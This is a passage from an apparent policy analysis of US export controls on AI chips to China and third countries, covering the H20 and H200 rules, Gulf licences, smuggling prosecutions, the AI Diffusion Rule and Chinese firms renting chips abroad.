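The government restricted the H20 by instructing companies directly, without changing the thresholds in 3A090. According to an Nvidia filing, officials told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or the other embargoed countries, or to companies with headquarters there. The requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, "or combination thereof". The last phrase is hard to apply because Nvidia's account gives no method for combining the two. The L20 and L2 seem to fall outside the requirement on any reading, since their memory bandwidths are 864 and 300 GB/s and they have no NVLink.

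Bandwidth was once more a reason to require a licence, a year and a half after BIS had dropped it from 3A090. The new criterion included memory bandwidth, which the 2022 test had not covered. It also avoided the old test's main weakness, because being slow in some other respect no longer exempted a chip.

The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS's definition of a supercomputer includes machines that perform 200,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers within a set volume. Each H20 performs 44 trillion, so about 4,550 of them reach that figure, even though the chip manages only 1 trillion on the 64-bit numbers scientists prefer. An AI company could easily want a cluster of this size, so the supercomputer rationale and a concern about AI lead to much the same restriction.

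Nvidia at first expected the requirement to cost it $5.5 billion (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The Commerce Department confirmed that it had also restricted the MI308, a comparable chip from AMD. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and for supplies it had committed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of the quarter's $44.1 billion revenue.

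Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. At an assumed $12,000 each, there would be about 383,000. They equal about 57,000 H100s by TPP and about 458,000 by memory bandwidth. Much of the disagreement over the H20 is about which of these two measures matters.

### The summer reversal and China's response

The restriction lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, and the first ones followed in August. President Trump then confirmed the unusual condition that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15 per cent or more but had not published any regulation requiring it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so it was unclear how the government could enforce the arrangement if a company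 refused to pay.

On 31 July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including that someone could track the chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. Press reports over the following weeks said officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to late October were about $50 million, roughly 1 per cent of sales in the quarter to April. The company said large orders had not arrived because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

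Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. His remark gave the Chinese government an obvious reason to discourage purchases of the H20.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. BIS turned this into a rule on 15 January 2026, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a statement by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that such sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

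Both chips still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case for chips below two ceilings.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2368 | 4,000 GB/s |

The ceilings appear to be based on the MI325X, which is 1 per cent below the first and 8 per cent below the second, according to figures in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The H200 is about a quarter below both. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is still excluded. The Institute for Progress estimates that even the B30A, the Blackwell chip Nvidia was reportedly planning for China, would have a TPP of at least about 28,800.

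A published BIS rule now includes memory bandwidth. Exporters must add up the bandwidth between the chip and all its working memory, regardless of the memory's type or location, leaving out anything already counted as interconnect bandwidth. A designer therefore can't lower the total by moving memory out of the package. BIS also asks for the chip's interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity but sets no limit on either.

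Most of the conditions are meant to protect US buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Volume is also capped. The total TPP of a given chip shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that chip that US customers have received for domestic use since it went on sale in the United States. For example, if US customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau.

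The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. This prevents Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the ceilings, as it had done in 2022 and 2023. The H20 apparently cannot qualify for the review either, although the review is open to a chip with 6.7 times its TPP, because Nvidia made the H20 for China and half of its American sales is close to nothing.

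The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch before they go on to China. This route also lets the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional problem with taxing exports.

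Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The rule makes no exception for published models, so the promise is awkward for a company such as Alibaba, which rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of many of its models.

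BIS expected the change to produce only about 100 additional licence applications a year. That estimate is plausible for a product with a few very large customers, but it is a poor guide to the number of chips involved.

### What was licensed, shipped and bought

China's reluctance was visible before the rule took effect. On 13 January 2026, the day BIS posted the text, Roy (2026) noted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

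Reuters reported in May that Washington had nonetheless cleared sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That would total a million if every company had the same allowance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve the sales faster. If they are right, the individual review that the January rule promised may have been less thorough than the rule's long list of conditions suggests.

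Deliveries lagged far behind. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) adds that this included Hong Kong. James reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, which Chinese officials permitted case by case.

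By November large numbers of the chips had left the United States, but most had not reached the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. James had written in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A stockpile in Hong Kong would be consistent with this, because US export rules treat the city as part of China.

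Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stock of that size. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion pays for 96,000 chips. Earlier quarters can't make up the difference if Kessler's testimony in July was accurate. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or it may have shipped many in the days after the quarter ended. The two unnamed people behind the figure of 600,000 may also have been wrong, and Nvidia's own figure is safer to rely on.

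Under the January rule's volume cap, 600,000 licensed chips would require American customers to have received at least 1.2 million H200s. That isn't impossible for a chip on sale since 2024, but the licences would have used up a large part of what the cap allows.

Kress also said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. She had just replaced Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 and had resigned the previous week. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, including no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So at the start of December 2026 the January rule was still in force and 10 companies had approval, but Nvidia had no plans to supply them.

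### The argument over selling weaker chips

Supporters of the sales make two main arguments. The first is that developers have to rework programs written for Nvidia's chips to run them on Huawei's, so a Chinese company that keeps using Nvidia doesn't help improve the Chinese alternative, while a ban gives Huawei a captive market. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that to concede China would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. The second argument is that Chinese revenue pays for American research.

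Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese AI developers lack most, and that the sales supply it. They can point to China's low output of AI chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 2 per cent by 2027. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, that is three times the most Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025.

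Prices and orders also suggest a shortage. One of the people in the Hong Kong story said that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China at all, cost more than 20 million yuan. One source's asking prices are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with what the largest buyers were doing.

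The claim about research funding was reasonable in early 2025, when the H20 brought in a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, but it is weaker now. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres, and the licensed sales to China were 2 per cent of that. It also returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, nearly 12 times what it earned from those sales. Nvidia is therefore not short of money for research, though the argument may still hold for AMD, which is much smaller.

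The claim about dependence is harder to judge. Its weak point is the assumption that a Chinese company that buys an H200 would otherwise have bought a Huawei chip. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, H200 sales take no business from it and only add to China's total. This is likely for now, given the low output figures. If Chinese factories caught up with demand, American chips could take sales from Huawei.

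Beijing has kept out chips that its own companies want, so it evidently takes the danger of dependence seriously. This partly supports Huang and Lutnick, but it also shows that the United States can't create the dependence without Beijing's cooperation. The Hong Kong story summarises a July report by The Information that Chinese officials told companies they could have limited numbers of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, but were to give priority to Chinese processors for running them. This arrangement is close to the worst one for Washington, because China gets American chips for the work its own chips do poorly and reserves for Huawei the part of the market where Huawei can compete.

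On this evidence, opponents of selling the H200 to China have the better case, though the sales have probably done limited damage so far because so few of the chips have reached the mainland. The case against the H20 was weaker in 2023 and grew stronger as more AI work shifted from training models to running them.

A different product may supply more computing power than either. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with the export limits, so the January rule's conditions don't apply. The list price is about $11,700 per card. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the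 orders. Customers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to order more than they need, so 3 million probably overstates what the three companies could use. But even 5 per cent is 150,000 cards, several times the number of H200s that had definitely reached mainland companies by November.

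## Licences for the Gulf states and other third countries

Chips above the limits, such as the H100, could reach China through a third country, and the 2022 rule did little to prevent that. An exporter could send 10,000 H100s to Riyadh or Hanoi without a licence, unless a separate restriction covered the buyer or the exporter knew the chips were going on to China.

### Which countries need a licence

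In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6. Group D:1 brought in Vietnam and several former Soviet republics, including Kazakhstan and Georgia. Group D:4 brought in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, as well as Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan.

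Countries in Country Group D:4 are subject to the licence requirement unless they are also in A:5 or A:6. Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so an exporter needs no licence to send H100s to Tel Aviv. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 but in neither A:5 nor A:6, so the same shipment to Riyadh needs one.

BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the same countries, so the licence requirement also covers a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Riyadh.

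The stated reason for the longer list was the risk that buyers in these countries would pass chips on to China and Macau. But the D groups were not designed to predict where AI chips would be diverted. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were in none of the three groups, so the country-based requirement did not apply to them until November 2026.

| Destination | Relevant groups in 2023 | 3A090 chips under the 2023 rule | From 19 November 2026 |
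|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence |
| UAE | D:4 | Licence, presumption of approval | In A:5 since July 2026 |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence |
| Israel | D:4 and A:6 | No licence | No licence |
| Singapore | A:6 | No licence | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Malaysia | None | No licence | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |

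### Approval for most, denial for some

A presumption of approval applied to most of the added countries, but a presumption of denial applied to Macau, the countries in group D:5, and any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. In late 2023, a Vietnamese university that ordered H100s could therefore expect a licence. A university in Cambodia, which was then in group D:5 because of a US arms embargo, could expect a refusal, as could the Vietnamese subsidiary of a Chinese company.

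BIS also required exporters to print a controlled chip's classification on the commercial invoice, including whether it falls under 3A090.a or .b. A reseller in Dubai then knows from the invoice that re-exporting the chip may require a US licence. The requirement won't deter smugglers, but it makes it harder for anyone handling the chip to claim they didn't know it was controlled.

The longer list created a problem for the many manufacturers that assemble and test electronics in the added countries. If an American server maker had a factory in Vietnam that mounted H100s on boards for a customer in Germany, the chips would need a licence to enter Vietnam even though nobody there would use them.

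To avoid this, BIS issued a temporary general licence, a standing permission with an end date. It covered integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution, on two main conditions:

- The company receiving the chips could operate in a listed country, but neither it nor its ultimate parent could have its headquarters in one.
- The final use had to be outside the listed countries, by a company without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country.

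The American company's factory in Vietnam met the first condition, but a Vietnamese-owned factory doing identical work did not, so its supplier had to apply for an individual licence. The permission even covered foreign-owned factories in China, so restricted chips could enter the country as long as they left again. BIS evidently thought this risk was smaller than the damage from halting production.

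The temporary licence expired on 31 December 2025. By then, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created a lasting exception for manufacturing, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Morrison Foerster lists this exception among the few parts of the rule that BIS kept in November 2026.

### The Gulf, from letters to licences

In a quarterly report filed on 28 August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that US officials had told it to seek licences for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. The Commerce Department responded that it had not blocked chip sales to the region. The two statements are compatible because a company that must apply for a licence may still receive one. The October 2023 rule turned the instruction to Nvidia into a published requirement for all exporters.

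The UAE was the most important case. Its leading AI company, G42, had money, government backing and a history of working with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. Members of Congress feared that American chips in its data centres would benefit China. G42 said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement that involved the US and UAE governments.

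Licences came slowly even though the presumption of approval was still in force. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials had slowed approvals for large shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. In September 2024 BIS offered an alternative, under which it would vet a foreign data centre once and then allow shipments to it without individual licences.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 that September. If Microsoft calculated these amounts by total processing performance (TPP), they equal about 6,800 and 19,000 H100s.

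Much larger plans followed President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported preliminary terms that would allow the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Nvidia announced a first sale of 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Despite these agreements, each shipment still needed a licence. According to Bloomberg, BIS issued the first Nvidia licences under the Emirati agreement in October, after the UAE had made plans to invest in the United States in return.

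In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Counting each as one B300 processor with a TPP of about 56,000, the allowance for one company is

35,000 × 56,000 = 1.96 billion TPP

That is the TPP of about 124,000 H100s, or roughly 60 times that of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain for training, because the B300's TPP is based on its performance with 4-bit numbers and most training uses longer ones. Even so, each approval was far larger than anything the government had licensed for Microsoft in the UAE.

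### How the UAE left the list

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into group A:5, making it the first Arab country in that group (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*, 2026). The UAE left two other groups at the same time (Al Bayan, *أمريكا ترفع الإمارات إلى المجموعة A:5 ضمن ضوابط التصدير*, 2026). One of them was presumably D:4, which had brought it under the 2023 rule.

The change covered only some buyers in the UAE. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Emirati government and approved companies could now receive AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI.

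Under the 2023 formula, a country in A:5 needs no such list, because the exclusion covers the whole country. The likely explanation for the list is that in July 2026 the regulations still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had stopped enforcing but not yet repealed. BIS restored the 2023 formula in November, and its plain wording seems to free ordinary Emirati buyers from the licence requirement too, except those with parent companies in China or other embargoed countries. An exporter would want BIS to confirm that before relying on it.

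BIS justified the upgrade mainly by citing the US alliance with the UAE. Freifeld quotes the bureau's statement that the UAE "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. BIS also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These reasons have little to do with whether chips exported to the UAE will remain there, though they may be good reasons to favour an ally.

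The rule also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) noted that MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with Trump's family to invest $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks.

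Saudi Arabia got no comparable upgrade, and Humain's suppliers still need licences. The two largest buyers in the Gulf were therefore under different rules a year after they received identical allowances in November 2025.

### Where the chips leaked

The case for requiring licences for third countries depends on how many chips were reaching China through them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the best-known estimate. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times put the value of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China in the previous three months at $1 billion or more.

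Prosecutions give firmer evidence about individual routes, although charges are still only allegations.

| Case | Alleged goods | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025: three men charged with fraud | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, final destination unclear |
| California, August 2025: two people charged | H100s and other Nvidia chips | Singapore and Malaysia |
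| Florida, November 2025: four people charged | 400 A100s shipped, and attempts to ship H100 systems and H200s | Malaysia and Thailand |

In December 2025 the Justice Department also announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. These cases contradict the May 2025 claim by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted.

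The public cases do not establish how many chips were smuggled in 2024. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, Grunewald and Fist's low figure of 10,000 chips would be worth $300 million, and their median $4.2 billion. The Singapore and Houston cases together involve about $550 million, though not all of it in 2024, and some of those servers may never have reached China. These cases make the low figure easy to believe. The median requires a much larger trade that nobody has prosecuted, which is plausible for smuggling but hard to check.

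Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, writes that another company, the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is nearly three times the value of the median estimate for 2024, but it covers all the deals, and Johnson says only that some of the chips may have gone to China.

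People have also overestimated the flow of chips through Singapore because of Nvidia's accounts. In the financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of the company's revenue, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 per cent. Multinational companies often pay through Singapore for chips that go straight to data centres elsewhere, so a large invoice total is poor evidence of smuggling.

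None of the routes in the table runs through the Gulf or Vietnam. BIS may have chosen the wrong countries in 2023, or the licence requirement may have worked and smugglers moved to places without one. The California case is weak evidence against the second explanation, because prosecutors date the scheme from October 2022, a year before BIS required licences for the Gulf. Singapore and Malaysia have major ports and large electronics industries, and would have attracted smugglers anyway.

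The evidence supports BIS's claim that chips were reaching China through third countries much better than it supports its particular list of countries. The Gulf raised a separate concern because its buyers planned to build enormous clusters under their own control, and some had close ties to China. A licence is a reasonable way to impose conditions on a few such buyers, even if no one there ever smuggles a chip. It does less to stop a reseller in another country with forged paperwork.

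### Whether licences drive buyers to Huawei

The objection that export controls help foreign competitors applies to third countries too. A buyer in Riyadh who waits a year for an American licence may order from Huawei instead, and China would gain customers and influence.

So far, the evidence from the Gulf is more against this than for it. G42 removed Chinese equipment to improve its chances of getting American chips, so the licence requirement gave Washington leverage over a buyer it might otherwise have had to persuade with money. Huawei also had little to sell. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only low thousands of an older chip. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a system with up to 3,000 Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the statement within a day or so.

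The objection applies more strongly to delays. A buyer can plan around a licence that takes 60 days, but not around a review with no end date, and once a data centre is committed to one supplier's software, switching is expensive. The objection will also get stronger if Huawei can meet demand in China and still have chips left to export, which it was far from doing in 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

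In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace the country list with a worldwide system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the system as intended both to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to supply large chip clusters to countries and companies that accept security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements.

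Under the AI Diffusion Rule, exporting a controlled chip to any country would have required a licence or an exception. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have had almost unlimited access. China and the other embargoed destinations would still have faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world would have been in between, including the Gulf states, India, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. Israel, which the 2023 formula had exempted, would also have been in this middle group.

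BIS gave each country in the middle an ordinary allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per company each year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the allowance. Companies that passed a security review could get far more than an ordinary buyer.

This system fixed the main weakness of the 2023 list, since smugglers could no longer route chips through a neighbouring country where no licence was needed. But it also rationed chips to friendly countries that had given no sign of diverting them. The allowances soon looked small, too. In November 2025 the Trump administration approved 1.96 billion TPP for G42 alone, two and a half times the ordinary three-year allowance for the whole UAE, although G42 might have sought the larger allowance for approved companies.

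Nvidia, other American companies and foreign governments objected strongly. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. It argued that the rule would burden companies and insult dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were then unsure which parts were still valid, because the text remained in the regulations.

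Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that US officials had drafted a licence requirement for AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, but they did not issue it at the time. That same month, Malaysia introduced its own rule, requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of high-performance American AI chips.

### Five more countries in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the replacement rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said had "never been enforced". It restored the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. Most of the rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

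Naming the countries was the simplest way to cover them. Adding Singapore to a D group would have had no effect because Singapore is also in A:6, which the exclusion covers. BIS also kept the worldwide scope that the AI Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule, so it can control a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia.

BIS wrote that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The prosecutions support that for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but none of those described above ran through Indonesia or Brazil. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters story, connects the timing to pressure on Lutnick after reports that his department had ignored smuggling. BIS's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026),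 contains an unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licence for the five countries, provided the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without applying, but a Malaysian, French or Japanese company has to apply. This gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. The security argument only partly justifies it, because large Japanese companies, like large American ones, have a great deal to lose from a smuggling scandal.

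The exclusion may also be too generous to small companies. The California, Florida and Houston cases all involved businesses registered in the United States. A smuggler could set up an American parent company with a subsidiary in Malaysia and name the subsidiary as the recipient. Lying about the final user would be illegal, as in the earlier cases, and the reports should make the scheme easier to trace. But BIS would receive those reports without having had to approve the sale. Requiring a minimum size or a record of compliance would have been safer than relying on where a company has its headquarters.

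Shipments already on their way have a conditional grace period of 30 days. The rule gives 90 days to data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned and other embargoed customers, although Johnson reports that the 90 days are for pending chip sales.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

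## Chinese-owned companies outside China

If export rules covered only a list of destination countries, and Japan was not on it, a Chinese company could buy H100s for its own data centre in Tokyo. In the 2023 rule, BIS covered such purchases with a headquarters test, which depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based. The test applied to companies that bought chips but not to those that rented them, and several of China's largest AI developers later rented chips.

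### The headquarters test

Under section 744.23(a)(3) of the export regulations, as BIS wrote it in 2023, a seller needed a licence to send a 3A090 chip to a country outside the D groups if the seller had "knowledge" that the chip was destined for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also applied to shipments to close allies such as Japan and Germany. BIS said it was aiming at Chinese cloud companies that might set up servers abroad so that Chinese developers could keep training their models.

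In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose a new company in Singapore orders 800 H100s, negotiates from an office in Shenzhen and pays from a Chinese bank account. The seller can't avoid the knowledge test by not asking who owns the company. But a seller who checks properly and is deceived by forged ownership records probably doesn't have knowledge.

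The condition applies at the time of the export, so if a Chinese company buys the Singapore company a year later, the original seller has not broken the rule. A later transfer of the chips to another Chinese-owned company would need its own licence.

BIS did not settle what "headquartered" means. In the same document that brought the test into force, it asked for comments on the definition and on whether exporters could get the information they needed to apply it. The test is hard to apply to Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company two years earlier. Under the 2023 rule, Megaspeed would need a licence to buy chips in Singapore if the Chinese company was still its parent, but not if the split was genuine.

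### A subsidiary, a joint venture and a rented cluster

If a Chinese internet company's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore orders 100 servers with eight H100s each, the seller needs a licence under the 2023 rule because the ultimate parent is in China. The 2022 rule did not require one. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. The seller also needs a licence if it is a Taiwanese server maker, since BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to match. Selling through a Singaporean distributor doesn't remove the requirement, because BIS wrote that this rule applies if the Chinese-owned company is any party to the transaction, such as the purchaser or the end user.

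Suppose a Singaporean company owns 70 per cent of a data-centre joint venture and a Chinese company owns 30 per cent. The venture is headquartered and managed in Singapore. The test sets no ownership threshold, but the ultimate parent is presumably the Singaporean company, so the seller needs no licence under the test.

The licence policy in the same section only weakly supports this reading, because it governs how officials review an application, not whether a seller has to make one. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025), in the version in force in early 2025, sets a presumption of approval for buyers based in the United States or a country in A:5 or A:6, such as Singapore, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority. A 45 per cent Chinese stake would be a much harder case if the other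 shareholders were small and the Chinese company appointed the managers. The answer would also change if the joint venture planned to hand the chips to its Chinese partner, because they would then be destined for a Chinese company.

A Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s for its data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rents them all to a Chinese AI developer. The Malaysian company keeps the chips, while the developer sends its data and programs over the internet and gets back a trained model. Under the 2023 rule, the chip seller would have needed no licence, even if it knew about the rental from the start.

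The third arrangement gives the Chinese developer almost everything it would have got from the first, and it can be cheap. DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million cost of training its V3 model using an assumed rental price, so a developer that rented 2,048 suitable chips abroad at that price could have done the same training run for the same amount without owning any of them.

### Why renting was legal

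*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 legal opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated this conclusion in 2014. Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a chip does not move when a customer rents it.

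This made sense when the main worry was that a foreign buyer might take equipment apart or use it in a weapon, but it makes less sense for AI training, where the valuable product is the model. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at any time, which is an advantage over selling the chips. But once training is finished, the customer can download the model, and cutting off the customer after that achieves little.

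BIS saw the problem in 2023. In its request for comments, BIS described the concern as customers using rented infrastructure to develop large AI models with both civilian and military uses. It suggested that a rule might apply above some number of parameters, amount of training computation or amount of data. It then asked cloud providers:

- whether they could feasibly comply with further regulation
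- how they would recognise that a customer was developing such a model
- what they would have to do to address the security concern with as little change to their business as possible.

The second question is the hardest to answer. A provider can easily see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not be able to see what the customer is calculating, and many customers would refuse to let it look. The rule that BIS wrote three years later relies mainly on the number of chips and the length of the rental.

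There were some limits on renting in the meantime. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a Chinese company. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models. The January 2026 policy on H200s also required buyers to screen remote users, but only as a condition of licences for chips going to China and Macau.

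### Chinese developers on foreign chips

According to press reports, several Chinese companies used chips abroad or planned to. The table converts the reported numbers into H100 equivalents based on TPP, assuming eight H100s per server in the first case and a TPP of about 40,000 per Blackwell chip in the others.

| Reported case | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineers renting servers in Malaysia (Wall Street Journal, June 2025) | About 300 servers | About 2,400 |
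| INF Tech, a Shanghai company, using a cluster in Jakarta that belongs to an Indonesian telecoms company (Wall Street Journal, November 2025) | About 2,300 Blackwells | About 5,800 |
| Tencent, through the Japanese company Datasection (Financial Times, December 2025) | Most of about 15,000 Blackwells | Up to about 38,000 |
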